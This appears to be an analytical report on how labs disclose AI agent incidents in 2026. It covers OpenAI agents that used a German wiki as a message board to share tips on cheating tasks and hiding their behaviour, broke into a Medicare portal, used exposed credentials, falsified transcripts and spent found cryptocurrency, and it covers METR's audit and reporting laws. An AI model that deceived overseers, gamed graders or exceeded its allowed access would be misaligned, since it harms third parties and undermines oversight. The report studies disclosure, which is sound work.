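| German wiki | Mid-May to about mid-July | Outside researchers and Reuters | Early September |
| At least 12 more websites | Partly May to July | Outside researchers | By 9 September |
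| First six cases under OpenAI's new framework | October 2025 onwards | OpenAI | 16 September |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | The Australian government, after OpenAI told it | September |
| Users' images on public hosting sites | Unclear | OpenAI | 25 September |
| Four more cases | June | OpenAI | Mid-October |

### The German wiki

DseWiki is a German-language site about programming that anyone can edit. It had received about 20 edits in the decade before 2026, according to SiliconANGLE. From mid-May 2026, AI agents made more than 15,000 edits in roughly two months. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the agents used its pages as a message board to swap tips on cheating in the tasks OpenAI had set them, on hacking and on hiding their behaviour from people.

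The wiki's moderators were the first to notice the agents' pages, and they began deleting them in June. One agent responded by setting up a backup page for the others. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". This was a strong hint that the agents were connected to OpenAI, but not proof, since anyone can name an account after a company.

On 4 September, four researchers in the Nightingale Collective, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx, published a report on the agents' posts. They could recover what the moderators had deleted only because the agents had posted on a wiki, which keeps old versions of its pages. On a site without a public history, the moderators' clean-up would have destroyed most of the evidence.

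### What OpenAI knew about the wiki

Reuters reported that OpenAI had known about the wiki for weeks. The best evidence for this is OpenAI's statement of 5 September, reproduced by Engadget, that it had "considered the wiki incident to be an instance of misalignment" like others it had shared. So OpenAI had apparently assessed the case and decided not to announce it, though it did not say when.

The researchers also found that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from web addresses linked to OpenAI. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees, but by Nolan's account the employees were complaining about executives, so the denial doesn't address their complaint.

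If OpenAI's staff did stop the agents, some of the staff knew about their activity by about mid-July, roughly seven weeks before the researchers published. The date is a rough estimate based on a start in mid-May and two months of activity.

The wiki is the clearest case of 2026 in which a lab withheld a failure it knew about, because outsiders can tell that OpenAI had something to report. In Dye's model, they normally can't tell a company that is hiding something from one that has nothing to report. OpenAI knew about the wiki and judged that the public didn't need to know, whereas it did not know about the Hugging Face break-in while it was happening.

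OpenAI did send the European Commission an incident report about the wiki. The Commission confirmed this on 7 September but wouldn't say when the report had arrived. If it arrived before 4 September, OpenAI thought the case serious enough to tell a regulator but not the public. If it arrived later, the press coverage may have prompted it. The Next Web points out that an agent-filled wiki doesn't clearly fit either category in the EU's code of practice, security breaches or serious harm, so OpenAI may have been unsure whether it had to report the case.

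Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar had asked OpenAI whether it knew of other cases like the Hugging Face breach. After the wiki story, Ryan complained that OpenAI had refused to answer. His complaint seems fair, because an honest answer would have included the wiki agents, which had used a shared message board to help each other cheat, much as the agents behind the Hugging Face breach had.

### More websites within days

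The wiki report set other people searching. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, lists some of what they had found by 9 September:

- Agents had made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher, leaving links to help each other with tasks.
- They had exchanged more than 100 messages on simple text-sharing sites, some of them about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa.
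- Kenneth DeGraff, a researcher, found that agents had picked up other people's access keys on the open web and used them to get data from an FBI crime-statistics site. The data were public, and the researchers stressed that the agents had not hacked a private FBI database.
- DeGraff also linked agents to Vanderbilt University's public web statistics, which showed tens of thousands of requests for a single news page and exposed one user's access key.

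OpenAI had allowed these agents to use the web, so the researchers think they were a different group from those that attacked Hugging Face. No sandbox had failed, so the cases are less alarming as security breaches, but a better sandbox would not have prevented them.

The evidence that the agents were OpenAI's is weaker for some of these sites than for the German wiki, and Nolan writes only that they were "seemingly" built by OpenAI. The company did not immediately respond to her questions. Byrd told her that the new traces dated from both before and after the period in the original report, so the activity probably extended beyond the two months on DseWiki.

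Outsiders also added to what was known about the Hugging Face attack. Researchers at Parse published a technical reconstruction of it on 25 September. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604*, an entry in a public catalogue of AI failures, notes that the agents had created nearly a million shortened web links for the attack and had tried to reach Hugging Face's private Slack messages. OpenAI responded that the findings were consistent with activity it was already investigating. That may well be true, but OpenAI had published its own technical report a month earlier, and readers could not have known what else it was investigating.

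### Should a lab publish the tenth similar case?

OpenAI said it had not announced the wiki case because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared". It pointed to three earlier documents about agents using the internet in unintended ways, including its safety page for GPT-5.6. Another was probably a July post about an internal model that had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In that post, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, OpenAI wrote that during "limited, monitored internal use" it had seen unwanted behaviour that its earlier tests had not caught.

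OpenAI added that it had always treated misalignment as a research topic and written about it in system cards. That explains the threshold, because researchers who want to know what models can do learn most from the first example of a behaviour, and few people would read another paper describing the same one.

The AI Incident Database also groups similar incidents together, but only if they have the same causes, harms and AI system. The wiki case differs in at least the harm. The agents wrote thousands of posts on DseWiki that its moderators had to delete, whereas the limited use inside OpenAI did not harm an outside website. OpenAI has not published enough to establish whether the causes were the same.

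Unlike OpenAI, which recorded nothing in public, the database also lists similar incidents under the first one, so the total remains visible. By late September OpenAI had sorted its agents' misbehaviour on other people's systems into five types and notified more than 100 organisations. A lab that published only the first case of each type could have covered all of that with five reports, and readers couldn't have distinguished it from a lab that had only five incidents.

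What a reader gains from further reports depends on the question:

| Question | First case | Tenth similar case |
|---|---|---|
| Can models do this? | Answers it | Adds almost nothing |
| How often does it happen? | Barely helps | Gives a rough rate, if the lab also says how many runs it searched |
| Did the lab's repair work? | Can't show it | Shows that it failed, if the case came after the repair |
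| How quickly does the lab notice? | One example | The start of a pattern |
| How many cases remain unpublished? | Can't show it | Can't show it either |

If a lab finds one case of a failure in 100,000 test runs, and cases are independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in four million to one in 18,000 (a 95% confidence interval). If it finds ten, the range narrows to between about one in 21,000 and one in 5,400. Real cases aren't independent, because one badly designed task can cause hundreds of them, so the true uncertainty is wider. A reader who has heard about only one of the ten cases would also underestimate the observed rate by a factor of ten.

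Further cases can also show that a behaviour is worse than it first looked. On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed that models had uploaded data and a task image to public hosting sites on two occasions. On 25 September, it announced that agents had posted images supplied by its users in 53 instances, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). The standard it had applied to the wiki did not require this second announcement, because the behaviour was much the same. But customers now knew that their own pictures could be among those posted.

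OpenAI deserves credit for that disclosure. The links were not publicly listed, so outsiders would have had trouble finding them, and the company had already got the hosting sites to remove most of the images.

The best argument for a similarity threshold is that a full report on every case would take up investigators' time and make the important ones hard to find, as Grossman feared broad disclosure laws would. But a lab could report a repeat case in a single line with the date, the model, the kind of organisation affected and the day the lab noticed. That would answer most of the questions in the table. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends a similar split, in which a lab puts some information in the report and keeps the rest, such as records of an agent's reasoning, for investigators who ask for it.

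Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, identify seven choices that shape a reporting system, including who reports to whom, which incidents count and what happens afterwards. The first choice, the system's policy goal, largely decides this dispute. A system meant to warn researchers about new dangers can skip the tenth case, but one meant to hold a company to account, or to check whether its repairs work, has to include it. OpenAI was using a rule suited to research, while the wiki's moderators and members of Congress wanted the second kind of system.

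Under this threshold, the lab also decides what counts as similar, and nobody outside the lab can check that decision until someone else finds the case.

### The Medicare portal

When OpenAI wrote on 5 September that it was "past time" to set standards for disclosure, it had known about the Medicare breach for about three weeks and had not yet told the Australian government.

The agent was researching public spending on medicines when it bypassed the portal's restrictions. The breach happened on 18 June, and the notification came 84 days later, on 10 September. OpenAI was unaware of the breach for roughly the first 60 days, and better monitoring would have shortened that part of the delay. OpenAI then chose to wait the remaining weeks, which Kwon later conceded was a mistake.

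OpenAI emailed its notification to the cybersecurity staff of Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI would in future use "all the right channels", so that several parts of the government would hear of an incident.

Accounts of the damage differ. Information Age reports that OpenAI confirmed its agents had accessed data within at least five federal and state government websites, and describes the data as non-public. According to TechSpot's more specific account, *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026), the confirmed unauthorised access was limited to the Medicare portal, and the agents had used only public information on the other sites. Either way, the breach seems to have been technically minor, and Kwon called it "not super-sophisticated".

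The incident was politically serious, even though a lab that ranks failures by how impressive the hacking was would have put it near the bottom. Jo Briskey, the MP who chairs the inquiry, called it "utterly unacceptable", and the government began considering making companies report AI-related cybersecurity incidents.

### OpenAI's reporting framework

OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, 11 days after promising it. The framework, which the company calls voluntary, covers which cases OpenAI will report, how the process works and what each report contains.

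The framework sets the time limits of six and twelve business days that Fried and Sabin report, and it has a slower track with no fixed limit for larger investigations. OpenAI may publish an initial notice before it finishes an investigation and withhold the details for longer.

The criteria for what to report are looser than the time limits. OpenAI says it will favour transparency even when it isn't sure how significant a case is, which would have favoured publishing the wiki case. But it also says it still wants to develop more objective criteria with other labs, researchers and regulators, so for now its staff decide using their own judgment. OpenAI describes its first reports as covering "unexpected or concerning model behavior". If it applies that description to later cases, it may keep part of its old threshold, because behaviour it has already seen many times is no longer unexpected.

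The lack of an industry standard, which OpenAI cited on 5 September, only partly excuses its earlier silence. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, already covered external reporting of critical safety incidents. OpenAI had no rule for misalignment that it considered less than critical, but it didn't need other labs' agreement to write one, and it wrote one in under two weeks once it was under pressure.

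Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Axios that the company was acting voluntarily because there was no industry-wide framework, and that he hoped OpenAI's framework would inform shared standards and regulation. Publishing first also lets OpenAI influence the rules that others may later apply to it.

### The published cases

The first six reports appeared alongside the framework. In one, an unreleased model of the Astra family had written instructions into its own summaries of its work, including directions to ignore messages from developers. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to hide mistakes and had made up missing historical data. Another model looked for exposed access keys and made up a company's earnings when it couldn't find them.

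One of the six was about agents using a software service inside OpenAI as a message board. OpenAI had described very similar behaviour on the same service in August, so it was no longer treating similarity to an earlier disclosure as a reason to stay silent. Fried and Sabin's list of the six does not include the German wiki.

By 16 October, the total had reached 19. OpenAI rated two of the four newest cases "critical". In one, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had at first blocked it. The model had repeatedly questioned in its written reasoning whether this was ethical. In the other, a model looking up public data got into an organisation's internal systems and changed them. A third model paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet it had found, reasoning that the money was "effectively abandoned".

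Forlini reports that in the hospital case, the automated grader, a second AI model that scored the first one's work, marked some of the answers that resulted from unauthorised downloads wrong and others right. OpenAI may therefore have rewarded the model for some of those downloads. Readers could not have learned this from a count of incidents, and it is more useful to other labs than the website's name would have been.

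The dates give a rough test of the framework. In the most recent case, on 6 October, an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings. The case was public by 16 October, at most eight business days later. The cryptocurrency payment was made on 26 June, OpenAI discovered it in September, and the report appeared in mid-October. OpenAI thus seems able to publish quickly when a case stays inside the company, while cases that involve other people's property take longer, as the slow track allows.

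The total of 19 is imprecise. The uploads to public hosting sites happened in October 2025 and January 2026, but Fried and Sabin count them as one case. This may be why they date the earliest case to October while Forlini dates it to January. OpenAI leaves out most victims' names, so outsiders can't always tell whether a new entry describes a failure they have already heard about from someone else. And 19 was only the count as of mid-October, when OpenAI was still searching its records.

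### Why affected organisations hear first

OpenAI sends notices as it finds cases, starting with those in which its agents may have bypassed security, disrupted an online service or otherwise harmed a website. TechSpot says OpenAI also writes when it can't tell whether an organisation meant its information to be public, so a notice doesn't necessarily mean a break-in. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations, and some of them probably suffered no harm.

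OpenAI publicly described five types of activity in anonymous summaries: bypassing access controls, using exposed login credentials, injecting commands into websites, reaching the inner workings of running software, and "agent spam". The last is OpenAI's name for agents posting on other people's sites, as they did on the German wiki.

In computer security, people who find a flaw in a company's software normally report it to the company privately, so that it can fix the flaw before attackers learn of it. OpenAI's *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy* applies this practice to flaws that OpenAI finds in other people's products. After a second security engineer checks the finding, OpenAI prefers to contact the maker's security team or an official coordination centre, and by default avoids public bug trackers. OpenAI also tells its agents' victims first, which is why, as Altman told Politico,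 it often leaves publicity to them.

The victim may also have good reasons to control the announcement. A hospital or government agency may need to warn the people whose data it holds before they read about the breach in the news, and it knows better than OpenAI whether the data were sensitive.

The custom for disclosing security flaws assumes that the person who reports a flaw did nothing wrong. An independent researcher who finds one usually wants to publish it, and often gives the company a deadline, commonly 90 days, after which the details come out even if the company objects. When OpenAI's own agent has exploited the flaw, OpenAI may prefer silence as much as the victim does, and then neither has a reason to set a deadline. The affected organisation's customers might want to know, but they have no part in the decision.

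Private notification also works badly for sites like DseWiki or a teacher's chemistry site, which have no security team to contact. The usual security argument for telling only the victim is weak for agent spam, because the agents' posts were public and there is little to keep secret.

A lab can announce a failure and still protect the victim's identity. OpenAI did this with the hospital data, without naming the website or the country. It could do the same for every confirmed case as soon as the organisation has fixed its flaw, and publish a running total of notices by type. Outsiders could then see how many of the 100 involved a break-in.

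Altman argued that OpenAI was already disclosing more than most companies would. He said many firms would not report a model that had logged in with a password somebody had posted on the web. He may be right, but nobody can count the incidents that other firms keep quiet. His example also makes the login sound a little more acceptable than it was, because posting a password publicly does not give strangers permission to use it.

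### Searching 50 petabytes

OpenAI uses AI systems to search its records for possible incidents, and people then examine the evidence, according to TechSpot. The search costs more than $500,000 a day, or roughly $3 per processor per hour, so the figure probably covers little beyond computing.

OpenAI can afford to search for its own failures, but a small lab could not easily do the same. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a company searches for bad news only if it expects to gain more than the search costs. By September, OpenAI had strong reasons to search that had little to do with impressing customers. Outside researchers were finding its agents' traces for free, and two states were investigating it. A lab that nobody is watching faces the same kind of costs but has much less to gain.

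The order of the search also affects the published record. OpenAI is working backwards month by month from the Hugging Face breach in July, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens*. Most of the 19 published cases date from May or June. Its agents may have suddenly begun to misbehave that spring, since the models were becoming more capable, but OpenAI would also have searched those months first. The record may show few cases from the winter only because OpenAI had not yet searched that far back.

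## How much can outside investigators and employees reveal?

Outside investigators can reveal a lot about the events a lab lets them study, but the lab decides what they may see and publish. Employees can reveal things the lab would prefer nobody to study, though it can fire them for sharing too much. METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face breach is the best-documented case, because their report describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

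### The terms at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July 2026 and started at its offices the same evening. They made three visits, totaling six days.

METR's investigation of the breach relied partly on one of OpenAI's own models. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, because it had some 1,300 transcripts, most of them far too long for three people to read. It used them to run agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the breach. METR warned that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. In one case, its summary failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. The evaluators never caught Sol lying, but they weren't confident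 they would have noticed.

OpenAI said it started the investigation period on 26 June because agents first gained administrator control of its internal software service that day, nine days before staff discovered this. It ended the period on 13 July, when agents made their final serious attempt on Hugging Face. The evaluators' own analysis supported the end date, but the agreement didn't allow them to check the start date.

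Nearly all of their transcripts came from 7 July or later, so Blumenthal's complaint about a single week of data described the evidence almost correctly. By OpenAI's own timeline, agents misused the service from 20 April to 19 July. The transcripts cover about 7 of those 91 days, but they include the whole attack on Hugging Face.

The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six were similar to ones METR had proposed on 28 July in a post about how outsiders could investigate such incidents. They covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and why, whether they hid it and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the ExploitGym test had contributed to the misbehaviour. This question was fair, since many of the tasks were impossible, but it was also convenient for OpenAI because the answer could shift some of the blame from the models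 to the test.

METR's post had raised three other topics that the agreement left out:

- whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how training had produced the behaviour, and how OpenAI could correct it

Someone deciding whether to trust OpenAI's next model would probably learn more from these three than from most of the seven.

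### How to check that a lab has handed over everything

Investigators who rely on a lab's records may miss evidence in records the lab didn't give them. The evaluators could ask OpenAI for more data but couldn't search its systems. They also couldn't run the research model that had driven most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

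OpenAI had chosen the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, a method that could easily miss agents who had helped in other ways. The evaluators found a good way to measure the gap. They had a copy of the message board as well as the transcripts, so they could use one to test the other:

1. Pick 100 messages from the board at random.
2. For each message, search the transcripts for the agent that wrote it.
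3. Treat the share of messages with a known author as an estimate of how much of the agents' activity the transcripts cover.

An earlier version of this test had exposed large gaps, so OpenAI invited the evaluators back in mid-August. On that last visit, they traced 93 of the 100 messages to a specific action and six more to a likely author. METR concluded that its transcripts came from agents responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. With one miss in 100, the true share could plausibly be slightly below 95%, so METR was slightly overconfident, but not by enough to matter.

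The test would expose a lab that held back transcripts on an awkward subject, but not one that deleted the same agents from both sets of records. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did this. Agents had also tampered with the records, falsifying actions in at least 96 transcripts (about 7%). Every case the evaluators found was a small experiment, but they couldn't rule out better-hidden cases.

### Facts that came from the evaluators

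METR's report summarizes the prompt, which OpenAI never published. According to the summary, OpenAI clearly told each agent to exploit only one specified flaw and that it would fail if it used any other method. This makes it less likely that the wording encouraged the agents to attack other systems, although outsiders can't read the exact text.

In the interviews, one OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain situations, which might explain why they took orders from each other so readily. The agreement didn't allow the evaluators to look into this. In a footnote, METR adds that several researchers said these models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. It doesn't say when the researchers learned this. If some of them knew in May, OpenAI had more warning that month than the single observation it has admitted to.

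The evaluators also looked for agents that had tried to warn a person about what was happening. They found none, though between three and six had considered it.

### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI agreed at the start that the evaluators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information. Almost everything they had seen was non-public, so OpenAI could have cut nearly all of their findings.

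OpenAI seems to have used this power mainly to protect trade secrets. The evaluators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version. The evaluators paraphrased others and used curly brackets to mark the paraphrases. Rivals could study a model's raw reasoning for clues to how OpenAI trained it, or train their own models on large amounts of it. A hundred short excerpts would be far too few to train a model on, so the limit of thirty can only have helped to keep OpenAI's training methods secret.

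The limit kept some evidence from readers. In one passage, an agent seemed unsure whether its falsified record would fool the scoring system. The evaluators hadn't picked that passage as one of their thirty, and they weren't certain enough of its meaning to paraphrase it, so readers get a one-sentence description instead.

OpenAI also removed details of how it had trained and used the research model, and of how often the agents' virtual computers had restarted. The restarts erased parts of the transcripts. One of METR's calculations put the loss at 7.5% of the agents' running time. METR thinks this overstates the activity lost and prefers an estimate of 3–4%, but its reasons are redacted, so readers can't check them.

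METR put a summary statement on the first page of the report saying that, apart from gaps noted in the text, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". If OpenAI had cut something important and the two sides had failed to agree on how to describe the cut, METR would have had to reveal that in the statement.

This partly solves the problem Milgrom raised, that buyers can't check a seller's claim to have reported everything. Unlike readers, the evaluators can compare the two versions of the report, and they have their own reputation to protect. But the statement covers only what OpenAI showed them and the questions they were allowed to answer.

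OpenAI's influence on METR's report went beyond redactions. OpenAI commented on successive drafts between 2 and 24 August, and METR corrected errors and changed the structure, emphasis and tone in response. Seeing the drafts also let OpenAI prepare for everything METR was going to publish. METR did not see OpenAI's own report before it came out, although OpenAI had used METR's findings to write it, so METR couldn't correct anything in it. A chance to comment might have been useful, because OpenAI's technical report and METR's disagreed about the agents' main motive.

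### The fear of not being invited back

In another footnote, METR acknowledges that its evaluators knew their report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders after serious incidents, and that this "impacted judgment calls" as they drafted, edited and negotiated redactions. The evaluators say they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

Even an evaluator who cares only about informing the public can have good reason to soften a report. Suppose a sharply worded paragraph is worth 5 to readers but lowers the chance that the lab will allow another investigation from 80% to 50%. If that investigation would be worth 20, the expected loss from including the paragraph is 0.3 × 20, or 6, which is more than the 5 it gains, so the evaluator will leave it out. An inspector whom the lab couldn't refuse would include it, because annoying the lab wouldn't affect the next investigation.

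The footnote doesn't identify the judgement calls, so readers can't correct for them. Since the evaluators stand by their claims, the judgement calls most likely affected the report's tone and which criticisms the evaluators thought worth making. So it's reasonable to take the report's criticisms at face value, but not to conclude from a lack of criticism that OpenAI did well.

### A strong precedent with narrow limits

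METR and Redwood both said, with good reason, that the exercise "sets an excellent precedent". OpenAI let them in while its own investigation was still open, showed them unredacted reasoning, and made time for interviews during a crisis. The extra transcripts it supplied for the last visit showed that agents had successfully falsified records.

Blumenthal took a much less favourable view, writing that OpenAI had "dictated the terms of the audit". The agreement excluded the subjects on which outside findings could have hurt OpenAI most: the effectiveness of its safeguards, the extent of the security damage, and how it had investigated the breach and planned to prevent another.

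OpenAI shared more records than it needed to but restricted questions. The main risk is that the next lab copies only the restrictions. A lab could limit the investigation to one week of its choosing, hand over the transcripts from its own keyword search, refuse a second visit, and still describe the result as an independent investigation that followed OpenAI's example.

### The arrangements announced in October and November

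One-off investigations start only after somebody has noticed a failure, but labs have begun to give outside evaluators ongoing access. Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in opening up more to outside evaluators, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that six METR staff now had access similar to that of its employees. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) said that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company. Apollo tests models for deceptive behaviour, Transluce builds tools for examining AI systems, and Goodfire studies what happens inside models as they work.

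| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI (August) | METR at Anthropic (October) | Four assessors at OpenAI (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they can examine | Seven agreed questions about a period OpenAI set | Employee-like access for six people | An agreed scope for each organisation |
| Who can redact | OpenAI, any non-public information except the general terms | Anthropic, narrowly | OpenAI, confidential information |
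| Who can delay publication | Unclear, but OpenAI reviewed every draft | Unclear | OpenAI can request a delay |
| Who can veto a report | Unclear, but OpenAI could redact almost everything | Nobody at Anthropic | The assessors publish independently |

Anthropic's terms for METR look the strongest, mainly because they allow only narrow redactions. If a lab can remove anything it hasn't already published, its promise not to veto reports means little, because readers would learn nothing new. Whether OpenAI's November terms improve on August's therefore depends on what it counts as confidential. They are a clear improvement if that covers only trade secrets, security flaws and personal data, but much the same if it covers everything non-public.

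OpenAI's right to request a delay is reasonable when a flaw still needs fixing. The assessors can presumably refuse, but those who want to keep their access may not feel free to. METR's August footnote suggests that such pressure works without anyone making a threat.

Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish, so readers need to know which terms apply to a report before they can interpret what it leaves out.

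Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is only partly right. Bank examiners have more power to find problems, because a bank can't send them away, whereas Anthropic invited METR and could presumably end the arrangement. But METR can publish its findings, while American bank examiners' findings are normally confidential by law.

Standing access should make it easier to come across failures that nobody has reported, such as the late-May observation at OpenAI. It could also make labs easier to compare. METR now works inside both companies, so it could in principle count incidents at each by the same method and publish the two figures together. Neither lab would then have to disclose its figure first, but each could probably object that its figure was confidential.

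### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators depend on employees to explain records and point out what is missing, so they will learn less if employees are afraid to talk to them. OpenAI gave its staff reason to worry about talking to evaluators around 1 October, when it fired three people who worked on safety. Early reports suggested that the three had shared confidential information with an outside evaluator, but the publicly established facts support only a narrower claim.

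Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Mikita Balesni had also worked on it. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). An OpenAI spokesperson said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). OpenAI has not said publicly what the information was or who received it.

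The three gave their own explanations a week later. Korbak said OpenAI told him, without giving details or putting anything in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said he was told he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, implying that he had leaked trade secrets, which he denies.

In Wang's case, she said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. Korbak, Wang and Balesni add in their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that she opened one sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

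OpenAI denies punishing anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR that each of the three had violated policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. That wording suggests some of it involved an evaluator, though OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR in its statement to Forlini. METR declined to comment.

The clearest disagreement is about the rules. OpenAI says the three broke "clear policies", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026). Korbak and colleagues write that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that the company was developing its policies "in real time". Both could be partly right. OpenAI may have had a clear general policy on confidential information but no clear guidance on applying it to evaluators it had invited in. OpenAI could help settle the question by publishing the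 rules that applied in August, without revealing anything about the three people.

Without more evidence, outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals were fair. An employer may have good reasons not to describe a former employee's misconduct in public, such as protecting the employee's privacy or avoiding a lawsuit, but it may also stay silent because its case is weak.

The firing affects other staff no matter who is right about it. The letter says that former colleagues have become afraid to speak. An OpenAI researcher who gets a question from METR now knows that the company fired METR's last technical contact, and that he says it was for how he talked to METR. The safest response is to say less, so METR's next investigation may depend on people who are more careful than the researchers it interviewed in the summer.

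The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. That hasn't happened. OpenAI said in October that it agreed with their recommendations, which included keeping its promise to bring in outside auditors, and METR was among the four assessors it named in November. Another was Apollo Research, where Balesni had been a founding member. OpenAI evidently still wanted outside assessors, but it is harder for outsiders to tell whether its employees can speak freely to them.

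### The case for confidentiality

Labs and outside evaluators both need lab employees to keep some secrets. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood unredacted transcripts because it expected them to follow an agreement about what they could publish. If it had thought that any evaluator or employee might leak the rest, it would probably have shown them much less. Some transcripts contained Hugging Face's private data or details of flaws that attackers could use, so a leak could also have harmed people outside OpenAI.

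Confidentiality also protects candour inside the company, because staff are more likely to write down a worrying observation if they don't expect it to reach the press. If leaks become common, managers tend to share information with fewer people, so fewer people can notice that something is wrong. The three former employees also say a leak did harm. They deny being the source for an article in *The Information* about OpenAI's Astra model, and say it undermined their efforts to get several labs to agree on limits.

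Individual employees also see only part of an event. Even the outside evaluators couldn't reach confident conclusions after their first visit, so an employee who had gone to a journalist at that stage might have sincerely given a badly mistaken account.

The weakness in this case is that the same rules cover trade secrets and embarrassing facts, and the lab decides which is which. Under a company's policy, a date or a missed warning can be as "sensitive" as a training method. It would help if someone other than the managers responsible for the failure made that decision, such as a board committee or an outside evaluator who had read the material. Korbak and colleagues sent their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, including its Safety and Security Committee, only after they had lost their jobs.

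Their letter also shows how much former employees can hold back. Two of the three had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, but its four pages contain almost nothing new about the breach. They may have felt bound by confidentiality agreements or wanted to show that they could be trusted.

### What staff told Axios

Other employees have given journalists information anonymously. On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. The story drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said both labs had models far more powerful than their public ones, and these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests.

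Some sources thought the labs could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether their companies should keep future frontier models for internal use only.

The number of sources makes it unlikely that the report reflects the views of only a few unhappy people. But it is much stronger evidence of what staff believe than of what the models did. METR could tell readers how many transcripts it had read and how it had tested them for gaps. Readers of an anonymous account don't know what the sources had seen or whether several of them were repeating the same story.

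Anonymous sources have been right before, as in Reuters' July story about OpenAI's slow detection of the breach. They can also draw attention to cases that no outside evaluator has been asked to examine, such as the German wiki. Their reports are most useful when they show outsiders where to look and someone with access to the records can then check the claims.

The Axios report came less than two months after the dismissals at OpenAI, so clearly not everyone had been scared into silence, though fear may have changed how people spoke. An employee who thinks it's dangerous to be seen talking to METR could decide it's safer to call a journalist anonymously, even though METR would be better able to test the claim. A lab that punishes employees for talking to METR may therefore see more of them talk to journalists anonymously.

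Some people resign to speak openly. According to NPR, a researcher left Anthropic in September, partly because of the Hugging Face breach, and issued public warnings that drew lawmakers' attention. A named person's claims are easier to judge than an anonymous source's, but people who resign lose access to new information.

Neither company's reply to Axios was a denial. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, and that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. An unreleased model may never get a system card, and the public would then depend for information on the lab's own incident reports, the evaluators it invites and its staff.

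## What must a lab report by law, and who gets to read it?

In December 2026, no American law required a lab to tell the public that its agents had broken into somebody else's systems. California had the only state reporting law for frontier labs in force, and state officials said the law didn't require OpenAI to tell even the state about the Hugging Face breach. European rules probably required a report, but only to a regulator that keeps it confidential.

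### What the laws require

California's law is *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. New York's counterpart, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, describes the RAISE Act's reporting rules in detail. In Europe, the AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a code of practice adds the details. Labs can choose whether to sign the code. Meta refused, but it must still follow the AI Act.

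| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Events that count | Deaths, injuries and catastrophes, plus some cases of a model deceiving its developer | "Critical safety incidents", with California's definition of catastrophic risk | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, violations of fundamental rights, disruption of critical infrastructure, serious cybersecurity breaches |
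| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours after the lab has good reason to believe an incident occurred, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office |
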